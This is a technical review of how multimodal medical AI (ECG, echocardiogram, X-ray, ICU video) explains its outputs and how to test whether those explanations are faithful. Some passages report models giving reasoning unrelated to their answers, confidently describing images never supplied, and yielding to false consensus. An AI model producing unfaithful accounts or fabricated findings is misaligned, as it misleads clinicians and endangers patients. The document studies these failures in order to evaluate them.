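Integrated gradients scores each feature by multiplying its change from a baseline *b* to the input *x* by the average gradient of the model's output F along the straight line between them. The average is an integral, which in practice is approximated with 50 to 300 steps. The scores add up to F(*x*) − F(*b*). Suppose that F is the product of an ECG feature with value 2 and a video feature with value 3, and that both baselines are 0. The output is 6, and each feature gets a score of 3, the same equal split of the interaction that Shapley values give. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at *x* would give each a score of 6, for a total of twice the output.

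An all-black baseline causes a particular problem in ultrasound, where blood looks black. The difference *x*(*i*) − *b*(*i*) is zero for every fully black pixel inside the ventricle, so those pixels score exactly zero, even though the size of that dark space determines the ejection fraction. The bright walls around it get all the credit. Using a blurred copy of the loop as the baseline, or using loops from other patients, would be better.

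**Occlusion** covers one part at a time and measures the change:

effect of part *u* = F(*x*) − F(*x* with *u* replaced)

Covering parts of the input and rerunning the model requires no access to the network's internals, so this method also works on a purchased model. Dividing the constructed X-ray into squares 16 pixels wide gives 196 squares, each of which needs an extra run. If the squares are too small, covering one barely changes the model's output. Gapp and colleagues warn that covering single pixels would therefore make an image look unimportant.

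Occluding one beat at a time also misses repeated evidence. If all ten heartbeats in the constructed ECG show the same abnormality, covering any one of them might lower the probability only from 0.82 to 0.81. The ten effects would add up to 0.10, although replacing the whole ECG lowers the probability by 0.18. Covering groups of beats would show their combined effect.

Each heatmap explains one particular output, and the screen should show which one. In an example from Gapp and colleagues, a patient's chest X-ray shows a catheter. The region that mattered most for the output "support devices" mattered least on average across all 14 possible outputs, so it was red on one map and blue on the other.

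To combine the two levels, Gapp and colleagues multiply a part's share within its modality by the modality's overall share. If one beat accounted for 30% of the ECG's effect in the constructed case, it would receive 0.3 × 0.183, or about 0.055 of the rise. This is an approximation, because the beat's importance may depend on what the ultrasound shows.

### Video: space and time together

Applying these methods to each video frame separately produces a series of still heatmaps, which can't show whether the model responded to a wall's movement. The network has to process several frames together, and the method has to score blocks that span both space and time.

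The blocks can be coarse. Suppose a video network reduces the 32 input frames to four steps in its last layer. Each step then covers eight frames, or 0.48 seconds, which is more than half a heartbeat. The constructed ventricle takes 0.36 seconds to go from fullest to emptiest, so one step could contain the whole contraction, and Grad-CAM on that layer couldn't show when the wall was slow.

Masking frames creates its own changes in movement. A black frame looks like a sudden flash. Removing a frame and closing the gap makes the heart seem to move faster. If the software fills the gap by blending the neighbouring frames, most of the movement survives, so the frame seems unimportant.

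Freezing the loop to remove motion makes the heart look severely diseased. The constructed model might then raise its probability of reduced pumping from 0.82 to 0.90, which would make movement appear to be evidence against it. A sounder comparison uses loops from patients whose hearts pump normally, matched for camera view and heart rate.

Shuffling a video's frames keeps every image but destroys the order. If the output hardly changes, the model probably relies on appearance, such as the size of the ventricle. The trace should then cite the ventricle's outline in particular frames, not sluggish movement, as the basis for the output.

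### Waveforms: beats and the intervals between them

Masking part of an ECG causes similar problems. Setting one heartbeat to zero creates a step at each edge unless the signal is zero there, and a network that detects sharp deflections may react to the steps. It also disrupts the rhythm. The constructed patient's beats are 0.8 seconds apart, so masking one leaves 1.6 seconds between R-waves, as if the heart had skipped a beat. Fading the signal in and out removes the steps but not the pause. It is better to replace the beat with an average beat, from either the same patient or healthy people, placed at the same time. The patient's own average keeps the rhythm but also keeps any abnormality present in every beat, so only the healthy average can reveal whether the output depends on such an abnormality.

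The software usually has to change all 12 leads together, because they record the same electrical event from different angles. Four of the six limb leads can be calculated from the other two. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. If the software masks only lead III, it creates an ECG that no patient could produce, and the network may still recover the masked information from leads I and II.

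Sometimes the evidence is the interval between beats. In atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder, this interval varies irregularly, and no single sample contains that irregularity. Integrated gradients with a flat baseline gives the flat stretches between beats a score of zero, even when their length matters. To test an interval, the software can move one beat, for example by 100 milliseconds, and fill in the flat stretches on either side. This lengthens one interval and shortens the next, so any change in the output reflects both intervals. The pointer in the trace should identify both R-waves and give the time between them.

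The model's input must also be long enough to contain the interval. Nagai and colleagues train their ECG network on 2-second segments drawn at random from 15-second recordings. At 75 beats a minute, a segment contains only two or three R-waves, too few to judge whether a rhythm is irregular. An attribution map for such a model could highlight a beat but couldn't trace the output to the rhythm of the full recording.

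### Why attention weights are not attributions by default

An attention layer gives each frame, lead or word a positive weight and then averages their embeddings using those weights. A weight shows how much of an embedding enters the average, but the embedding's effect on the output also depends on what it contains. Showing the weights as percentages of importance can therefore mislead, although it is easy because they add up to 1 and need no further calculation.

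Suppose an attention layer gives one frame a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the later part of the network turns the first frame's embedding into a log-odds score of 0.1 and the second's into 4, the frames contribute 0.09 and 0.40, so the frame with the smaller weight contributes more. If the second score were −4, that frame would lower the probability, but its attention weight would still be 0.1. If earlier layers have mixed the embeddings, as in LAMAE, the one labelled "frame 28" may also contain a good deal of information from frame 10.

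If a model's last step only takes an attention-weighted average of a separate score for each frame, then a frame's weight × score is exactly its contribution to the output. Otherwise, a developer has to change the input to find out what matters. *Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026), a paper on drafting pathology reports, plots a related kind of weight, the shares that its gates assign to different image features, and rightly warns against interpreting them as causal measures of importance.

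In their model's ECG branch, Nagai and colleagues multiply each lead's weight from an attention layer by a Grad-CAM score over time to produce one heatmap. This heatmap has the weaknesses of both methods. They ran a pixel-removal test only on their X-ray map, which did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Many papers use the word "attention" more loosely. In *Multimodal Fusion of Echocardiogram Images and Electronic Medical Records*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) screened 26,936 patients for heart disease using four kinds of still ultrasound image and 12 items from each patient's medical records. They describe their heatmaps as showing where the model's attention lies, but these are Grad-CAM maps from its convolutional image networks, and the model has no attention layer. A cardiologist inspected the maps, and in a patient with a narrowed aortic valve they highlighted the valve and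 the turbulent blood flow. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but Yang and colleagues call the analysis illustrative and subjective.

The maps can't explain the model's final probability. The probability comes from XGBoost, a set of decision trees that combines the image features with the records. Decision trees don't provide the gradients that Grad-CAM needs, so each map can only explain what its image network would predict by itself. The trees might not have used the highlighted feature. The final probability is also an average over five random selections of images, so a map of one image covers only part of what the model used.

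In a second patient, the map highlighted an enlarged left ventricle that measured 6.95 centimetres across. The map shows where the network responded, but not whether it responded to the ventricle's size. It might look much the same if the network had responded to the brightness of the wall.

Yang and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, for the patient records. Age had the largest effect, followed by sex, high blood pressure and years since the patient first registered at the hospital. They present these results as consistent with known risk factors, but years of registration is not an obvious cause of heart disease and may partly reflect how long doctors have had to record a diagnosis. Attribution is useful here because it shows reviewers a questionable input. But the published ranking covers only the records, so it doesn't show how much of any patient's score came from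 the ultrasound.

### Choosing a method

The costs below are for one output in the constructed case:

| Method | Data type | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Whole modalities | 8 runs, or 701 with 100 other patients as the baseline | The split changes with the baseline, and a missing recording gets credit |
| Grad-CAM | X-rays and single frames; video and ECG if the network is convolutional | One run and one gradient calculation | A coarse map looks precise and hides evidence against the finding |
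| Integrated gradients | Any numerical input, if the developer can calculate gradients | 50 to 300 gradient calculations | Anything equal to the baseline scores zero, such as black blood or a flat ECG line |
| Occlusion of squares | X-rays | 196 runs | Evidence that appears in two places seems unimportant |
| Occlusion of blocks in space and time | Video | 196 runs for 49 regions in four periods | The mask changes the movement, and a frozen wall looks diseased |
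| Replacing beats | ECG | 10 runs with all leads together | A gap looks like a pause, and an abnormality in every beat seems unimportant |
| Moving beats | Intervals in an ECG | One run per moved beat | Each move changes two intervals |
| Attention weights | Models with attention layers | No extra runs | A large weight falls on something with little effect |

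## Models and agents that cite their own evidence

Attribution methods score the input after the model has produced its output, while some newer systems include their evidence in the output itself. For the constructed patient, such a system might write "the front wall of the left ventricle barely moves in frames 10 to 28" and link the sentence to those frames. A doctor can read that faster than a heatmap and open the frames to check it. But the sentence comes from the same model as the 0.82, so it can also be wrong, or be unrelated to how the model arrived at the number.

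### Boxes drawn with the answer

*QoQ-Med* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that accepts medical images, 12-lead ECGs and text. Separate encoders turn the images and the ECG into embeddings, which enter the language model alongside the question. The model writes out its reasoning, gives the coordinates of one or more boxes on the image, and ends with a diagnosis. Dai and colleagues trained versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 2.61 million question-and-answer pairs.

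They used reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, software scores them, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely. A further adjustment gives more weight to rare kinds of data and hard questions. The score is:

reward = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.2 × box overlap + 0.2 × format and detail

Box overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that a box shares with a reference outline divided by the total area the two cover. If the correct region on the constructed X-ray runs from 90 to 150 pixels across and from 100 to 170 down, and the model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 50 × 70 = 3,500 pixels and cover 4,900 in total, so the IoU is 0.71. The references in QoQ-Med are pixel outlines instead of boxes, so a perfect score is often impossible. The tightest box around an oval heart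 would score only 0.79 because the box's corners lie outside the heart.

The reward counts only the best-fitting box, so a model that draws four boxes, one of them in the right place, gets the same overlap score as a model that draws only that one. A reviewer still has to look at all four.

The reward also scores the diagnosis and the box separately. With full marks for format and detail, a correct diagnosis with a box in the wrong place scores 0.80. A wrong diagnosis with the box from the example scores 0.34. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for basing its diagnosis on the region in the box. Training therefore teaches the model to place boxes where an annotator would, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

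Dai and colleagues report that the boxes overlap the reference outlines about ten times as well as those of other open models, and about as well as those of o4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. The boxes could still be poor if the other open models rarely found the region, so a hospital would need the actual IoU for each kind of image.

It would also need to know how often the diagnosis beside the box is right. Across eight kinds of imaging, the smaller model reached an average F1 score of 0.286 with the new method, compared with 0.200 with GRPO, a standard training method. A score of 1 means no missed and no false diagnoses. The improvement is clear, but the new method scored only 0.125 on chest X-rays and 0.240 on ultrasound, and the ultrasound tests used breast and Covid-19 scans instead of echocardiograms.

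### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Clinicians rated most of the model's written reasoning as highly relevant to the diagnosis. However, relevant reasoning can be false, or true without affecting the model's answer.

Dai and colleagues show a chest X-ray on which the model correctly noted a pacemaker but answered "No finding" when it should have reported a support device. In an example in their appendix, the model correctly answered that a brain scan showed no bleeding, but its explanation reversed how blood looks on a CT scan without contrast. It wrote that fresh bleeding usually looks darker than brain tissue and that older blood looks brighter.

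A reviewer therefore can't tell whether the answer is right from whether the reasoning is sound. Mismatches in either direction are unsurprising, because the reward covers the format and detail of the reasoning but not whether it is true.

### Pointing to a heartbeat

QoQ-Med can draw boxes only on images. When its reasoning mentions an ECG finding, it gives no lead, beat or sample range, so the reviewer has to search all 12 leads.

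The model's results also leave the weight of the ECG unclear. Dai and colleagues tested the ECG, chest X-ray and health record together on hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, with these results for 48-hour in-hospital mortality:

| Inputs | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.563 | 0.583 |
| Text and ECG | 0.602 | 0.528 |
| Text and X-ray | 0.596 | 0.586 |
| All three | 0.642 | 0.597 |

Using all three inputs gave the best results, but adding only the ECG to the text raised accuracy and lowered F1. So a sentence about the ECG could describe a real abnormality that did little to improve the prediction. Dai and colleagues also mention GEM, an earlier language model for ECGs. It was trained only on ECGs, so it does not help weigh an ECG against an X-ray.

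A useful ECG citation would contain a measurement. In the constructed case, the model might write that the QRS complex, the sharp deflection around the R-wave, lasts 140 milliseconds in lead I, from sample 2,061 to sample 2,131. Those 70 steps of 2 milliseconds match the stated duration. If ordinary ECG software then measures the same complex at 95 milliseconds, which is within the normal range, the reviewer can reject the statement without knowing anything about the model.

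The same approach works for the ultrasound if the model cites outlines in frames 10 and 28 and the ejection fraction calculated from them. "Barely moves" is harder to check automatically because it gives no number. Agreement between the two measurements would show that the statement is true, but not that the 0.82 depends on it.

### An agent that searches days of video

QoQ-Med produces its citation and its answer in one pass. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call other software, known as tools. It can log these steps, which gives a reviewer more to inspect.

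Durante, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, built such a system at Stanford for intensive-care patients, using video from two cameras in each room together with the health record. A clinician might ask when a patient was using a phone and which drug followed. The model can't simply take in the whole recording. One day of video from both cameras would amount to about 57 million tokens, the units in which such models process data, and the models used here accept at most about a million at once. TRACER therefore builds an index as the stay goes on:

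1. For each minute, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) receives 60 frames per camera, one a second. It marks each of 15 actions, such as turning the head or handing over an object, as present or absent, and adds a short caption. An action counts as present if either camera's record includes it.
2. For each hour, a language model turns the 60 minute records and the medication entries into a report. Its instructions require a minute or a range of minutes for every event.
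3. When somebody asks a question, the agent searches the minute records, the hourly reports and the health record, with up to 25 tool calls. One tool sends a chosen minute of the original video back to a vision-language model with a new question, at up to five frames a second.
4. The viewer displays the tool calls. Clicking on a cited time opens that minute of video.

Durante and colleagues used existing models and trained none of them on patient data. TRACER doesn't process raw waveforms. It takes heart rate and blood pressure from the nursing record, so its citations can point to a minute of video or a charted value but not to an individual heartbeat in a waveform.

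### What the minute records miss

Everything the agent finds in the index depends on the minute records. Durante and colleagues tested these on 397 one-minute clips from 26 hospital stays, which people had labelled by hand:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 61.0% | Most accurate in the clip test |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.5% | 53.3% | Produced the minute records for 280 patients |

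Precision is the share of marked actions that really occurred, and recall is the share of real actions that the model marked. The better model got 84.8% of all labels right, compared with 77.7% for always choosing the more common answer for each action. It missed 39% of the real actions, while the other model, which cost less than a tenth as much, missed 47%. An action missing from the records may well still be in the video.

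The records also contain almost no sign of a blocked or unclear view. The model could answer "unable to identify", but it never did in a sample of 198,810 labels from the 280 patients. Even if it had, the software would have stored that answer as "absent".

Marked actions may be less reliable in daily use than in the test, because the researchers chose clips with varied levels of activity, and actions are rarer in ordinary footage. The cheaper model's test results imply that about 27% of the labels were positive. If only 10% were positive and the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 74.5% to about 46%, so more than half of the marked actions would be false. This estimate is rough because quiet minutes may be easier to label.

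Errors of this size matter less when researchers average over many patients, although a correct average doesn't guarantee that the record for any particular minute is correct. The 280 patients provided about 60,000 camera-hours, and 53 of them tested positive for delirium (acute confusion) at some point. Durante and colleagues counted the minutes with purposeful actions, such as using an object, gesturing or standing up. The median was 5.3% of minutes for patients with delirium and 14.6% for the others. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect sedation, since 5.0% of the sedation checks in the delirium group found deep sedation, compared with 2.0% in the other group.

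These patients also had unusually complete recordings. The researchers excluded 782 others because the two cameras' video did not cover their whole stay. In routine use, a trace would have to show such gaps.

### Whether reopening the video helps

The tool that reopens the video is meant to recover what the minute records miss. To test the whole system, Durante and colleagues wrote 144 multiple-choice questions about two stays with 264 hours of video. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the agent, TRACER answered 61.0% correctly. The same model answered 49.3% correctly when it received 475 still frames and the health record directly. The best agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.9%.

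They then added the tools one group at a time and averaged the results over three agents:

| Tools available | All questions | Events under 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Minute records | 43.7% | 27.5% |
| + hourly reports | 47.6% | 30.5% |
| + health record | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| + original video | 65.3% | 39.2% |

The original video helped the agents most with questions about short events, but even with it they answered only 39.2% of those questions correctly, and most questions had five options. A reviewer would most want precise citations for short events.

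The benefit also depends on which model interprets the reopened clip. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 39.4% to 54.5% on short events when it interpreted the clips itself, but reached only 35.8% when Flash Lite interpreted them. Qwen3.5 9B fell from 32.1% to 26.7% after it gained access to the video. There were only 33 questions about short events, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even when a log shows that an agent opened the video at 9:14, the agent may have misidentified what happened then.

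Without any patient data, Flash Lite answered 25 of the 144 questions correctly at least 80% of the time. An agent could therefore open the right minute, cite it and give the same answer it would have given without opening it.

The test provides little evidence about combining sources, because only eight questions required both the video and the health record. It included two patients, so it also can't show how well the system works on others.

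### An audit of the hourly reports

Durante and colleagues checked ten hourly reports, five from each of the two stays, and extracted 153 claims that somebody could verify. They found support for 129 of them, or 84%. The other 24 break down as follows:

- 12 cited minutes that only partly matched the minute records.
- 3 gave a misleading summary of how much the patient moved.
- 3 wrongly stated that an action did not occur.
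- 3 wrongly stated that the patient received no medication in that hour.
- 3 repeated the false statement about medication in a later section of the report.

Every claim that named a drug gave the correct drug, dose, route and minute, so the reports were more reliable about drugs that staff gave than about the absence of drugs. Claims of absence are also harder to check, because a reviewer who doubts "no medication this hour" has to go through the whole hour's record instead of opening a single minute.

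The 84% measures agreement with the minute records and the medication log, not with the video. If the minute record contains an arm movement that never happened, a report that repeats it passes the audit. Durante and colleagues acknowledge that the audit also can't detect omissions, and they call for a larger audit before deployment. They generated hourly reports only for the two test stays, so the results from the 280 patients provide no evidence about the reports.

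### Evidence memory and a verifier

*MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores its evidence as structured entries instead of prose. It starts with a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a score for whether the evidence is sufficient. If the score is too low, the agent chooses one of three tools. The first outlines regions of an image, the second retrieves guidelines, articles and similar past cases, and the third extracts findings from text.

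Each result goes into an evidence memory with its source, location, type and quality. A trained classifier, the verifier, then estimates whether the result supports a diagnosis, contradicts it or is insufficient to decide. The software updates the probability of each diagnosis with this rule and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × (support − contradiction))

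The constant η sets how strongly evidence counts. Suppose the constructed case starts with a probability of 0.60 for reduced pumping function and 0.40 for normal function. One finding has a support score of 1 for reduced function and 0 for normal function, and η is 1. The term for reduced function becomes 0.60 × 2.72 = 1.63, the term for normal function stays at 0.40, and the new probability of reduced function is 1.63 / 2.03 = 0.80.

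If the software counted the same finding again, the probability would rise to 0.92 without any new evidence. Something similar can happen in the published algorithm, which calculates each round's starting probabilities from a state that already includes the evidence memory, then applies the support from that memory again. Training may compensate for this, but a reviewer can't assume that each entry was counted only once.

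The agent works for at most four rounds with three tool calls. It flags a case for human review if its confidence is too low, if the contradicting evidence is too strong, or if it runs out of rounds. The strongest competitor in the tests was CARE, another agent that checks its answers against evidence:

| Measure | CARE | MedTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Evidence selection (F1) | 70.4 | 78.6 |
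| Overlap of image regions (IoU) | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Unsupported errors | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Cases flagged for review | 14.8% | 12.6% |

Lu and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as 5.4%, which is relative to CARE's score. In percentage points, it is 4.2.

They take the drop in flagged cases as a sign that the system avoids unnecessary reviews. But MedTRACE was wrong in 18.3% of cases and flagged only 12.6%. Even if every flagged case was an error, 5.7% of all cases were wrong but not flagged, which is almost a third of the errors. The share is higher if some flagged cases were correct.

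The unsupported errors are wrong diagnoses for which the selected evidence did not match what experts had marked. The 8.3% appears to be a share of all cases. If so, another 10.0% of cases combined a wrong diagnosis with evidence that did match, and these make up over half of the errors. A doctor who checked only whether the cited region contained the stated finding would miss them.

These results are at best indirect evidence about AI that combines video, waveforms and images. The three test settings pair health records with images, images with text, and ECGs with text, so none combines an image with a signal. An X-ray and an ECG appear together only in one illustrative case, where the system changes its leading diagnosis from pneumonia to acute heart failure. The tool that extracts findings runs on text-processing software, and the tool that finds locations works only on images. The evidence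 memory can therefore hold a statement about an ECG, but none of these tools can link that statement to a specific beat.

### Writing down the evidence before the decision

A model that has already reached a diagnosis may describe the image to fit it. *Structured Visual Evidence Decomposition for Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Screening* (Zhan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a sleep apnoea screening system designed to prevent this. A vision-language model first answers seven fixed questions about a photograph of the face and neck, without access to the patient's records. Software turns each answer into an evidence card that gives the visible finding, whether it raises or lowers the risk, and how strong it is. A language model receives the clinical profile only after the cards are made, and then makes the decision.

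This order stops the model from reporting a thick neck only because the record mentions obesity. The constructed model could similarly describe the ultrasound before it receives the referral letter. Its description would then be more independent of the letter, though not necessarily more accurate.

Zhan and colleagues audited all 4,494 answers about the photographs. Software could read every answer, and the model rated visibility as high in 93.88% of them, but neither figure measures whether the findings were correct.

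The final decisions were much weaker than they look. The system reached 88.47% accuracy, 94.86% sensitivity and an F1 score of 93.74% on 642 people. It follows from these figures that 584 of the 642 had sleep apnoea, and that the system correctly cleared only 14 of the other 58. A program that always answered "yes" would have been right 91% of the time. Tidy evidence cards therefore don't show that the decisions based on them are good.

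### What a citation is worth

A model's citations are part of its output and need checking like the rest. The cited evidence may not exist, or it may exist but have had no effect on the answer. A tool log is better evidence of what happened, because ordinary software can record each call without relying on the model's description. But the log shows only that a step ran. The answer may have been determined before the call, or the tool's result may not have affected it.

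Removing parts of a system shows that the steps matter on average. MedTRACE's accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points without its verifier, and TRACER's agents gained 13.5 points from access to the health record. An investigator explaining one patient's result can't tell from these averages whether a particular step changed it.

The best argument for citations is that a reviewer can at least open the evidence. If the constructed report states that the front wall barely moves in frames 10 to 28, and the loop shows it moving normally, the doctor can reject the statement within seconds without knowing how the model works. For specific claims about something visible, this is a real advantage over a bare probability or over a heatmap, which contains no claim that could be false.

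The reply is weaker for claims of absence and doesn't help with omissions, since nobody can click on a finding that the model left out. Nor does it help much when the cited finding is real but the conclusion is wrong. So the developer should decide for each kind of sentence what the system has to attach. If the constructed model also drafted a report, the list might look like this:

| Sentence in the draft | What to attach | How to check it |
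|---|---|---|
| "The QRS complex lasts 140 ms." | Lead I, samples 2,061 to 2,131 | Software measures the complex again |
| "The front wall barely moves." | Frames 10 to 28, with an outline that follows the wall | The doctor plays that part of the loop |
| "The heart is enlarged." | A box on the original X-ray, with the widths of the heart and chest | The doctor checks where the measurements start and end |
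| "There is no fluid around the heart." | Every frame the model received, and a list of those it did not | A second reader watches the whole loop |

The screen should label these links "evidence cited by the model". It shouldn't present them as the reasons for the 0.82 unless the developer has tested whether removing that evidence changes the number.

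## Testing whether the trace is true to the model

A trace can have matched clocks, a complete processing map and a convincing citation and still be wrong about what produced the 0.82. To check, a developer has to change something and see whether the output and the trace respond. The five tests below do this, and developers should run them before release and after every update, with pass marks set in advance. The pass marks given here are suggestions, because the field has no accepted ones.

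### Step 1: Randomise the weights

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In this test, the developer copies the model, replaces the copy's weights with random numbers and produces heatmaps from both versions for the same patients. Randomizing the weights removes what the model learned about hearts, so the copy's heatmaps should look different. If they look much the same, the heatmap method is mostly tracing outlines in the image.

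*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits the test to Adebayo and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation, a popular heatmap method, failed it. They also proposed a second version, in which the developer retrains the model on shuffled diagnoses. A method needs to pass both versions, but one that does can still be uninformative.

New methods can still fail randomisation tests. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), heatmaps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the weights in the last three layers of a photograph classifier were randomised. By contrast, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested its method on 100 photographs and reports an overlap (IoU) of only 0.042 between the regions selected before and after randomisation. That test randomised every layer, a bigger change, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

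Medical replications show that the choice of similarity measure matters. *LAYER* (2025), on low back pain, reports that average attribution scores fell significantly after randomisation. This is weak evidence, because a heatmap can become fainter everywhere and keep the same pattern. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) used several measures on medical images, and they gave conflicting results. The model's built-in heatmaps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. However, they shared only 10.9% of their highest-scoring tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance.

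Cosine similarity is misleading here because it is high for any two heatmaps that are nearly flat. For example, if four squares score 10, 9, 9 and 9 on one map and 9, 9, 9 and 10 on the other, the cosine similarity is 342/343, or 0.997, although the most important square is different on each map.

For the constructed X-ray, the developer can compare the 20 highest-scoring of the 196 squares in each map. Two unrelated maps would share about two of these squares. A reasonable pass mark is an average of no more than four shared squares over 100 patients. The same comparison works for segments of an ECG and blocks of video. It doesn't work for written citations, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish.

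### Step 2: Remove the cited evidence, then keep nothing else

Nnamdi and colleagues evaluate their selected evidence with two measures from research on text models. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the software removes the cited evidence. Sufficiency is whether the cited evidence alone reproduces the output. For one patient, the developer can calculate:

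comprehensiveness = p(all inputs) − p(all inputs except the cited evidence)

sufficiency gap = p(all inputs) − p(cited evidence alone)

A good citation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency gap close to zero. The sufficiency test should cover all the evidence the trace cites together, because an ultrasound finding alone can't reproduce an output that also depends on the ECG.

In the constructed case, the trace cites frames 10 to 28 of the loop as evidence that the front wall barely moves. The model received seven of those frames. Removing them lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.79, a comprehensiveness of 0.03. Removing seven random frames instead lowers it to 0.78. The cited frames therefore matter no more than random ones, and the citation fails. In practice, the developer should draw about 100 random sets and require the cited frames to have a larger effect than at least 95 of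 them.

The model may still use the front wall despite this failure, because the loop contains two and a half heartbeats and the same sluggish wall appears in frames that the test left unchanged. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) demonstrates this problem on real ultrasound. Its models estimated ejection fraction from 32 frames, two of which carried an expert's outline of the left ventricle. Replacing the ventricle in only those two frames moved one model's estimate by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a control region of the same size. Replacing it in all 32 frames moved the estimate twice as much as replacing the control region did. The first result alone would have led to the conclusion that the model doesn't use the ventricle.

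The developer of the constructed model should therefore cover the front wall in every frame. If this lowers the probability to 0.62, and covering a control region of the same size lowers it only to 0.80, then the model does depend on the wall. The trace should then cite the wall throughout the loop instead of only in frames 10 to 28.

#### How masking misleads

The material that replaces the evidence can distort the result, as it does for attribution scores. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters using a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed 5% of the image patches at a time, starting with the patches a heatmap ranked highest, and recorded the model's confidence after each step. The area under the resulting curve should be small if the heatmap is faithful,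 because confidence should collapse early. They also removed patches in random order for comparison:

| Order of removal | Area with black patches | Area with attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all three methods appear to do about as badly as chance, probably because the training data contained no such patches and they sharply lowered the network's confidence wherever they were placed. Attention masking excludes the selected patches from the network's calculations instead of covering them, and it clearly separates the methods from random removal. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a better network, though the problem with black patches probably would.

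Poolpol and colleagues also found that the heatmap has to be computed for the output being tested. When they averaged Grad-CAM over all three diagnoses, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not much better than random removal.

Attention masking works only for transformers, networks built from attention layers. Other remedies include:

- Realistic replacement. Han and Kim fill the ventricle with pixels from elsewhere in the same ultrasound image. Even this isn't neutral, because their software draws on the brighter pixels and blood is dark, so the ventricle may change more than a control region made of tissue.
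- Insertion. The software starts with a blank or blurred input and adds the most important parts first. The probability should rise quickly.
- Retraining. The developer removes the evidence from the training data too, so that the gaps no longer surprise the network. This produces a different network, however, and the result may say little about the one in use.

Since every replacement has some effect of its own, a citation should beat its control under at least two of them.

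### Step 3: Swap or withhold a recording

The developer next replaces a whole recording with another patient's. For the constructed patient, this could be an ECG from someone whose heart pumps normally. The donor should have a similar heart rate, and the software should line up the R-waves with the ultrasound, because otherwise a joint network may simply respond to the mismatch. Suppose the original trace cites a QRS complex of 140 milliseconds and the donor's lasts 95. The test has four possible results:

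| Output | Citation of the ECG | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match the donor's ECG | Pass |
| Changes | Still gives 140 ms | The model uses the ECG, but the citation comes from somewhere else, such as the referral letter |
| Stays at 0.82 | Changes to match the donor's ECG | The citation describes the ECG correctly, but the ECG may have no effect on the output |
| Stays at 0.82 | Still gives 140 ms | Neither the output nor the citation depends on the ECG |

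Using only one donor per patient can give a misleading result, because two different ECGs may happen to support the same probability. Using twenty would make the third and fourth results much more convincing.

Language models often fail to notice when an image has been swapped for one that doesn't match the clinical text. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), the best model, Claude 3.5, detected 35.0% of the mismatched images, and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. These models are old now, but developers shouldn't assume that newer ones don't have this problem.

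#### Answers without images

Withholding a recording entirely is a harsher test. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models 200 questions about images it never supplied, such as which type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. The questions did not indicate that an image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described a non-existent image more than 60% of the time on average. Most models did so 90% to 100% of the time when given the extra instructions that researchers commonly add in evaluations.

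Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, including an ECG, without supplying the images. They asked 200 times for each kind. The model sometimes answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall it named a disease more often. These diseases included ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack that needs treatment within hours. If an ECG failed to upload in a hospital, such an answer could set off an emergency response for a patient nobody had examined properly.

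The same study tested four models on six sets of questions about images or video. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical sets were among the easiest to answer this way. Some of that accuracy comes from ordinary guessing, since one medical set has only yes-or-no questions and random answers would get about half of them right. But accuracy fell in most categories when the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A test should therefore withhold the recording without telling the model, because a warning changes its behaviour.

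Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. On a set of questions about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The drop exaggerates the problem, because random guessing among five options would score 20%, so the filter evidently left behind questions on which the obvious guess is wrong. They caution that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

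Asking a model whether it is sure can't replace this test. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gave a model 60 questions from the Italian State Examination, once with the real medical image and once with a blank one. The model noted that the image was blank on 35 of the questions but declined to answer only four to six. When the researchers then claimed a consensus for a different answer, the model changed 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank. The study found no evidence that answers without an image were easier to overturn.

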